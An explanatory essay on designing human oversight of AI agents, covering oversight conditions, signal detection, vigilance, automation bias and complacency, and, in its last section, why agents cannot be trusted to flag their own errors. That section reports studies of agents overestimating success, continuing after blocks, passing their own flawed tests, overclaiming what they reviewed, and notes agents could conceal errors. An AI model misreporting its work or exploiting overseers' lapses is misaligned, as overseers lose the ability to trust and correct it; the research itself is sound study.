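# Designing human oversight of AI agents that keeps people attentive

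## What a person does when supervising an AI agent

A person overseeing an AI agent watches software that acts on someone's behalf and steps in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening. The person monitors the system by observing what it does and produces, and intervenes by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else. Regulators rely heavily on human oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires it for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

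People are poorly suited to supervising AI agents. An agent works faster than a person can read, most of what it does is fine, and some of its errors leave no visible trace. Someone who has just checked a hundred good actions has an obvious reason to look less closely at the next one. That habit can become complacency, which means checking a usually reliable system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. Engineers and psychologists studied the same difficulty in cockpits and nuclear plants decades before language models existed. The challenge is to arrange the work so that the overseer, the person responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's errors, is still paying attention when an error occurs.

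### Agents, tool calls and action logs

There is no single agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system with tools for taking actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, adds some independent planning over several steps towards a goal set by the user. Together, these definitions describe an AI agent as a language-model system that pursues a goal by taking several actions with tools.

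A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that gives it a list of tools, such as one that searches a database and one that sends an email. When the model writes the name of a tool and the details of the action (recipient, subject, message), the software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. This exchange is a tool call. The model keeps making calls until the task ends. The damage a call can do depends on the tool. A tool that only reads customer records can expose them, while one that writes to them can also corrupt them.

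The surrounding software can also keep an action log, which records each tool call with its details, time and result. An email appears in the log because the software sent it, but the agent's own account of its work is text the model generated, so a sentence like "I have notified the customer" may be false.

Take an invented company whose agents handle customer accounts. Together they take 1,000 actions a day: they look up orders, edit records, issue refunds and send messages. Ten of those actions are harmful, such as a refund to the wrong person or a message that discloses someone else's address. The other 990 are fine, and nobody knows in advance which are which. An overseer who spent 30 seconds on each log entry would need more than eight hours to get through one day. (The example is kinder than real life in one respect, since it treats every action as harmful or harmless by itself. Real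 damage can come from a sequence of steps that each look innocent.)

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person acts. In the invented company, a refund would wait until an employee approved it, usually by answering a permission prompt, which is a request to allow one proposed action before it runs. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it, so the refund would go out if the employee watching did nothing.

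Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. The user of an agent is often also its overseer, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now inherit all of these duties while also trying to get their own work done.

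IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the next, the agent needs approval at significant points, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the loosest, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

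People also move along this range on their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

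That reading is plausible, but the data cannot show that the watching works. An interruption shows that a user noticed something, but counting interruptions doesn't measure what users missed. Users made 17% of the interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls from business customers and other developers, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some form and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying records by hand.

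### The four points at which people step in

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run. Nearly all the developers used agents several times a week or daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers grouped the answers into four kinds of oversight, which they present as a useful way to organise the findings and not as a complete list.

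Some developers put effort into setting limits before the agent started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions and considered it the most important part of the setup. Others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did once it started.

The developer and agent draft a plan together, and the developer often cuts the task into pieces small enough to test separately. Some developers wrote the core of the code themselves when the agent's plan kept missing the point. Knowing how much to spell out is hard. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may just write in a stop at T, while a good programmer would also add a setting for how long to stop.

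**Live monitoring** was rare. Most of the developers never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. They noticed problems through indirect cues, such as an abnormally long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The researchers suspect that much of this was because the tasks were small. Agents working on production software typically finished within a minute, which left little to watch. These findings may not apply to longer work. In Anthropic's data, the median turn was still about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

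The developers talked most about reviewing the code after the agent had written it. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code and understood it only superficially. It was also repetitive, because after each correction they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something elsewhere.

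Faced with this load, the developers took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four in the review stage:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful picture of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skimmed outputs, explanations and summaries of changes, and trusted that anything serious would catch the eye.
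- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language new to that developer a month earlier: "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

Each shortcut could fail. An agent can depart from its plan. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and the researchers cite earlier work on software fixes that passed their tests but were still broken. In the invented company, a test that checks whether a refund went through would pass even if the money went to the wrong customer. This is a silent failure, an error with no visible sign such as a failed test or a warning. Two different agents can also make the same mistake, so the agreement that reassured one developer could be misleading.

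It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible reading load, while Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews as evidence that oversight is getting worse. The interviews can't resolve the disagreement because nobody counted the errors that people missed.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that a person is effective in the role only if four conditions hold. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but the conditions are a useful checklist for judging these arrangements.

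Causal power means that the person can change what the system does, or at least its effects. Someone whose stop button does not work, or whose objections everyone ignores, lacks it. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to stay attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. A hiring manager who must also check that a hiring system is fair may lack fitting intentions if fairness means interviewing candidates who look weaker on paper.

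Suppose the invented company gives one employee the oversight job. The employee can halt any agent and reverse any refund, and sees the full action log next to the customer records needed to check it. The employee is also well trained and wants to do the job properly, and so has causal power, epistemic access and fitting intentions. But the job consists of reading 1,000 entries a day, 990 of them fine, and by mid-afternoon the employee reads past a refund to the wrong account without noticing it. The employee's self-control has failed, and a better stop button or a more detailed log would not fix that. Sterz and colleagues make the same point about someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

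*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small exercise in which workshop participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every test individually, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Other arrangements fail because the overseers have no power to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied, so it would have made no difference how alert or well informed its members were.

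On this account, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they meet three of the four conditions: causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If the job itself has made an employee inattentive, they are therefore not fully responsible for the missed refund, even if the company's records name them as the overseer. Sterz and colleagues warn against applying this directly to law, where definitions of responsibility vary.

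### Hits, misses, false alarms and the base rate

Whether an overseer notices errors is something one can count. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the task as signal detection, a framework from psychology for decisions about whether something is present when the evidence is imperfect. Every action is either harmful or harmless, and the overseer either stops it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose that the overseer in the invented company catches 8 of the 10 harmful actions and wrongly stops a tenth of the harmless ones:

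| | Overseer stops it | Overseer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action (10 a day) | Hit: 8 | Miss: 2 |
| Harmless action (990 a day) | False alarm: 99 | Correct pass: 891 |

With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the overseer stops 107 actions, of which only 8, about one in thirteen, are harmful. This is because the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is only 1%. When harm is this rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. Overall accuracy is also a useless measure when the base rate is low, since an overseer who let every action pass without looking would be right 99% of the time.

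The hit rate can mislead too. Imagine a more suspicious colleague who catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions but wrongly stops 198 harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell harmful from harmless, written d′, from the general readiness to stop things, written c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Both overseers have a d′ of about 2.12, so the colleague is no better at telling the actions apart. They differ only in c, which is +0.22 for the first overseer and −0.22 for the colleague. The colleague scores one more hit but raises 99 more false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, concludes that a test that counts only hits gives higher scores to more suspicious overseers.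 A reviewer can also score a hit by luck, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models in the overseer's role, separately records whether the reviewer names the rule that the error broke.

How suspicious an overseer should be depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 1% of actions are harmful, harmless actions outnumber them by 99 to 1. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, stopping an action therefore makes sense only if the evidence is at least 99 times more likely to come from a harmful action than from a harmless one. When a miss is 99 times as bad, evidence that is even slightly more likely to come from a harmful action is reason enough to stop. Preventing the deletion of a customer database would justify a great many false alarms, while preventing a mistaken refund of a few dollars may be barely worth an interruption.

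## Why attention lapses when automation usually works

An employee at the invented company spends a morning approving commands that an agent wants to run. After 200 harmless commands, the agent proposes one that it describes as deleting duplicate customer accounts. Because of a faulty filter, the command would also delete 300 live accounts. The employee looks at the prompt for two seconds and approves the command.

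Psychologists have at least five names for lapses that could end in that click:

- Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. On this account, the employee would probably have caught the same command at nine o'clock.
- The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when targets are rare. It depends on how often harmful commands turn up, whatever the time of day.
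- Complacency is checking a usually reliable system too little. The employee could have opened the list of accounts and did not.
- Automation bias is following a system's output, or treating its silence as proof that all is well, in place of looking at the evidence. Here the employee took the agent's description as a substitute for the command itself.
- Loss of situation awareness means no longer knowing what is going on. The employee may have read the command and still not known which accounts the agent was working on.

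The names for these lapses overlap in meaning, and researchers do not always use them consistently. The lapses are easier to tell apart by what the experiments behind them varied.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as their watches went on, even though they were thoroughly trained and had an obvious reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test (1948), people watched a pointer move in single steps around a clock-like dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. It also reports that in many later studies accuracy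 stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

In a substantial number of studies, tired observers became less willing to report a signal, while their d′, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, held steady. For example, an overseer might at first catch 80% of harmful actions and wrongly stop 10% of harmless ones, but catch only 60% of harmful actions by noon. If the false-alarm rate has also fallen, to about 3%, then d′ is still 2.12 and only the criterion c, which measures reluctance to report a signal, has changed, from 0.22 to 0.81. If the false-alarm rate is still 10%, d′ has dropped to about 1.53, and the overseer has become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

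Observers may shift their criterion because they learn how rare signals are. Their sensitivity itself seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, fast events or a heavy load on memory. Reading an agent's action log can involve all three. A faster stream of harmless events is enough to make people detect fewer signals, even if the proportion of signals stays the same.

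These findings do not apply directly to someone approving an agent's requests all morning, because a double step of the pointer lasts only a moment, while a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Results for complicated displays are also inconsistent. In one study, people watched three displays at once, and their detection declined from the first signal. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout.

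### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in images cluttered with other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for knives. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner on images where they had found nothing.

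Some of these misses may happen because people press the key too soon. In later experiments, observers who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes, which suggests that they had noticed the target. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. An undo button would therefore help an overseer who approves too quickly, but not one who never saw the problem.

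Experts are subject to this effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how specialists read the same mammograms in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a setting where it was common. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers when cancer was rare and 12% when it was common, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a news report on the study.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If overseers behave like these players, an employee who regularly catches mistaken refunds could still miss an unusual deletion.

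### Relying on the machine

Unlike the clock watchers and tool hunters, an overseer has a machine doing the job, which adds the temptation to assume that all is well. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, cites a definition from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and others. The definition describes complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

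The first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance came from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

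After about 20 minutes, people using automation whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When Parasuraman and colleagues had people do nothing but monitor, they caught failures very efficiently and the difference disappeared. The lapses therefore probably happened because people shifted their attention from a machine that behaved consistently to their other tasks, not because the display bored them. Many people who oversee AI agents also monitor a consistent system while doing other work.

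Automation bias concerns which evidence a person acts on. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Over the eight flights, 100 events called for a response. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave the wrong instruction on six others.

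Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students' misses were errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine doesn't alert them. These students also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%) although the correct reading was on the same screen.

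The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without the aid, because the aid was usually right. A company that saw only total accuracy would conclude that the aid was a success, and it might be correct, depending on how serious the missed events were. The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

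In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, nor did telling people that they must verify every instruction or displaying "Verify" beside each one. People who were taught about automation bias made an average of 2.59 errors of commission out of six, compared with 3.84 for people given ordinary training. They made no fewer errors of omission, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while an unannounced event gives them no cue.

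These were students with little at stake, but professional pilots have made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely warned of an engine fire. Five other indicators of fire were available, and the experimenters had reminded the pilots of them beforehand. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

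### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening that is relevant to the task. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, divides it into three levels, which Gawron summarises as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The employee might have perceived the deletion command, but could not have understood what it would do without knowing that the agent had switched from a test database to the live one an hour earlier.

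Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happens when people have to take over from automation. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice or make decisions. The researchers varied how much control participants kept, and then the expert system failed. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

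People can also lose track when another task takes their attention. Jones and Endsley examined 143 aviation incidents and found that the main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the pilot. Gawron cites the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami, in which the crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending.

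### Which lapse was it?

The employee's approval at 11:40 fits all five descriptions, and the approval record would look the same for each. Telling them apart requires comparisons, ideally with planted errors, which are known faults inserted into the work to see whether the overseer catches them.

| Lapse | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | The employee catches planted commands early in a shift and misses similar ones later, while the share of harmful commands stays constant. Performance recovers after a break. |
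| Low-prevalence effect | At the same point in a shift, the employee catches a command in a batch where harm is common and misses it in a batch where harm is rare. |
| Complacency | Screen records show that the employee opened the affected accounts less often than the risk justified. |
| Automation bias | The employee catches the command when the screen hides the agent's description, and approves it when the description is there. |
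| Loss of situation awareness | When someone pauses the work and asks, the employee cannot say which database the agent is using or what it will do next. |

More than one of these possibilities can be true at once. An employee who has lost track of the database has more reason to rely on the agent's description, and relying on it gives them less reason to keep track of the database. A sixth possibility is that the employee checked as much as was sensible and was unlucky.

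### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that such lapses follow from the way engineers divide the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about industrial plants where computers had taken over control from human operators. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a process partly because they regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient.
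2. Designers cannot automate everything. The operator keeps the tasks left over, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skills and knowledge that fade without use, and the automation has removed the practice.
4. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, and first has to work out what state the process is in.
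5. Watching is itself a job that people do badly. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.
6. The computer is there because it makes the decisions better or faster than the operator. The operator therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that automation may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them, and that a more advanced system may depend more on the operator's contribution.

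The fifth premise rests on vigilance research like Mackworth's, so it is less certain for complex displays than for clock-like ones. The third may understate the difficulty today, because Bainbridge's operators had usually run the plant by hand before the computer arrived, whereas the developer who shipped a feature in Go after a month with the language had little skill to lose. The sixth is too strong for some of agents' work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An employee can confirm that a refund went to the right account without being able to repeat the agent's search. The premise looks right where checking is as hard as doing the work, such as when judging whether a large code change is secure.

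### Attention as the common cause

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. It argues that the two are overlapping results of the same process, in which attention moves away from the evidence the person would need to check the machine.

In their model, how strongly someone tends towards complacency depends on the properties of the system (such as its reliability and how constant that reliability is), the person's traits and current state, and the demands of the situation, especially other tasks. This tendency changes how the person uses attention. They sometimes do not look at the evidence, or look without taking it in, so a record of what was on the screen, or even of eye movements, can make the checking seem better than it was.

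When a person doesn't check the machine's work and the machine was right, they save effort and suffer no harm, which strengthens their tendency not to check. If the machine was wrong, the person makes an error of omission or commission. Noticing the error weakens the tendency, at least for a while. With an agent that is nearly always right, the tendency is strengthened far more often than it is weakened. Silent failures make this worse, because an unnoticed error feels the same to the person as a success.

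The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Under the model, this may be because people who practice with a machine that works mostly learn that they can get away with not checking. Practice that includes failures is different and belongs under the training of overseers. The review is probably right that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but Skitka's second experiment did reduce errors of commission by about a third.

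The model is more useful for organising existing findings than for predicting new ones, because it lists many influences on attention without specifying how much each one matters. It could therefore fit almost any pattern of errors after the fact.

### How much the machine does

If passivity is part of the problem, people should cope worse with failures when the machine does more of the work. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of a task and when it chooses and carries out actions rather than only gathering and analysing information. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation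 failed. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

AI agents are well past that point. A finer scale by Kaber and Endsley, which Gawron reproduces, has ten levels and shows who monitors, generates options, selects one and carries it out. A permission prompt is closest to the seventh level, where the computer generates the options, a human selects one and the computer carries it out. But the prompt usually offers a single option to accept or refuse, so the human has less choice than that level implies. A human on the loop is at the ninth level, where the human shares the monitoring with the computer and the computer does everything else.

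Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) questioned whether the trade-off holds generally, after a study of licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied that the study did not properly test how people perform when automation fails. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports criticisms of the scales themselves, including that they do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and do not address the right design question. The trade-off is a reasonable default assumption for AI agents, but laboratory tasks with students are not a reliable guide to its size.

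### When looking less is sensible

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, thought researchers were too quick to accuse people of complacency. In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) start from the fact that an operator with several things to watch has to divide attention among them. A sensible operator looks less often at a source that rarely goes wrong. Some failures will then occur between looks, and the operator will miss them or find them late. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency, since even someone with a perfect checking strategy would miss some.

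The objection is reasonable for the 1993 experiment, which measured the share of failures people detected. Participants had two other tasks that needed their hands and eyes, so neglecting the automated one may have been a fair use of limited attention. But reliability alone does not explain the result. Some of the systems with constant reliability performed poorly throughout, and a sensible operator should have watched those closely.

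To show complacency, a researcher has to calculate how much checking would have been best and then show that the person did less. Moray later used the word "eutactic" for checking at the best rate and "scepticism" for checking more than that. For a single approval the calculation is simple. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, h the chance that a check would reveal the harm, L the loss it would prevent and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

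p × h × L > k

At the invented company, 1% of actions are harmful. Suppose a check reveals 80% of them and takes 30 seconds of an employee's time, which costs $0.50. Checking then saves money only if the harm would cost more than $62.50. An employee who approves $20 refunds without checking them is saving the company money, even though some will be wrong. But if deleting live accounts by mistake would cost $100,000, a check is worth $80 even when only one such command in a thousand is harmful. The approval at 11:40 was therefore complacent if the employee could have known what was at stake.

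For a human on the loop, the question is how often to look. Suppose that failures begin at a rate of λ per hour, that each costs D dollars per hour until someone notices, and that a look costs k and always reveals a failure in progress. If the person looks every T hours, a failure runs for T/2 hours on average before anyone sees it. The total cost per hour is k/T + λDT/2, which is lowest when

T = √(2k / λD)

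If an agent fails once every ten hours, an unnoticed failure costs $200 an hour and each look costs $0.50, the best interval between looks is about 13 minutes. If the agent becomes ten times more reliable, the best interval grows to about 42 minutes, so the overseer should look about a third as often even though failures are a tenth as frequent. An overseer who follows this schedule may find a failure that began 40 minutes earlier without having done anything wrong. Looking only every three hours would be complacent, even on a day when nothing fails.

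In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which a computer aid diagnosed faults. They worked out in advance which readings a person would need to inspect to verify each diagnosis. They could then measure complacency by how many of those readings the participant didn't open, whether or not the aid was right.

p is the hardest number for an overseer to supply, because people estimate how often an agent fails from the failures they notice, and they notice fewer when they check less. Suppose the employee inspects a random half of the 1,000 daily actions and catches 80% of the harmful ones in that half. The employee will find about 4 of the 10 harmful actions and, if the rest stay hidden, will put the failure rate at 0.4%. By the first formula, that estimate raises the loss at which a check seems worthwhile from $62.50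 to about $156. The employee then has a reason to skip more checks, and will find even fewer failures the next day. Each decision to check less can be reasonable given what the employee knows, but the employee still ends up checking much less than the real error rate warrants.

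## Why an agent cannot be relied on to flag its own errors

An overseer who doesn't know how often an agent fails could simply ask the agent. It has a record of every step it took, and asking costs almost nothing. At the invented company, the employee could stop reading 1,000 log entries a day and read only those where an agent had written that it was uncertain, stuck or wrong. This is self-flagging, and the case for relying on it rests on four premises:

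1. When an agent fails, it recognises the failure.
2. It reports what it recognises.
3. The overseer acts on the report.
4. Silence therefore means that an action is safe to leave alone.

The fourth premise follows from the other three only if each holds nearly all the time. If each held in 80% of cases, the overseer would act on only about half of the failures.

The first two premises can fail separately, and the remedies differ. Take the agent whose faulty filter deletes 300 live accounts. If it reports that it has removed the duplicates, nothing in its record shows that the filter was wrong. Now suppose that the filter was right but the database refused 40 of the deletions, and the agent still reports that it has removed the duplicates. This time the evidence is in its record. Researchers usually can't observe what a model "knows", so they test something more modest: whether evidence of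 the failure had reached the model, or whether the model gives lower estimates of success when it has in fact failed. (An agent could also conceal an error deliberately, but self-flagging can break down without that.)

### Agents' estimates of their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve than for those they couldn't.

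The researchers also offered models a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half. The models could see the results of their earlier attempts. Some learned to decline more contracts, but even at the ninth, every model overestimated its chance of success, putting it above 50% on average. Their decisions were roughly sensible given these overestimates.

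On longer programming tasks, the researchers asked the models for a new estimate after every tool call. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the first step, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

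In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 harder programming tasks. After each attempt, another copy of the same model examined the code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
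| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For flagging, the low discrimination is a bigger problem than the overconfidence. If an agent were always 38 points too optimistic, a company could subtract 38 points from its estimates, but subtraction can't separate successes from failures if both get the same estimates.

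Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the code was correct, helped somewhat. If a company had flagged any attempt with an estimated chance of being correct below 70%, the ordinary review would have caught 28% of the failed attempts and the bug search 55%. But GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount for good code as for bad, so the bug search did little to help it tell the two apart. The other two models' estimates fell further for bad code, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

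Results for newer models are mixed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence in its answers to research questions but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's stated confidence nearly matched how often it was right. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting, and every model overestimated it, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

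Agents can give more accurate estimates of their success when asked later. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' average confidence fell from 77% halfway through a task to 65% by the end, but their actual success rate was 31%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which studied agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings, found that all eight models judged their work more accurately afterwards than beforehand, but still generally overestimated how much they had completed. Accurate confidence therefore seems achievable for some models on some tasks, but a company would have to measure the accuracy of its own agents' confidence on their own work before relying on it.

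Passing an agent's own tests can also be weak evidence that its work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software in stages, the agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the researchers' hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), another programming benchmark, explains that an agent writes tests from its own reading of the specification, so the tests confirm a misreading instead of exposing it. At the invented company, an agent that misunderstood what counts as a duplicate account would probably check its deletions against the same misunderstanding.

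### When the evidence is in the record

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had evidence of a problem. They took software repairs that agents could complete and blocked them, for example by making the source folder read-only. For each attempt, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to establish that it needed outside help.

Agents reached that point in 98.6% of blocked runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and about a third continued until they hit the 80-step limit.

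The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions on when to use it. The agents gathered the evidence just as quickly as before, but the share that ran to the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Many of these agents had probably detected the problem but had no clear way to report it and no permission to stop.

The tool worked much better for some models than for others. GPT-5.6 Terra submitted a request for help in 93.7% of blocked runs, and Qwen3-Coder 30B in 19.7%. The tool also caused a few false alarms. In ten runs, the agent gave up on a temporary fault that another try would have cleared.

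An agent can easily notice a refused write because the software returns an error. The faulty filter would not return an error, so the agent would have no sign that it should use a tool for requesting help.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service, and to say what they had covered. All the files would have fitted in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

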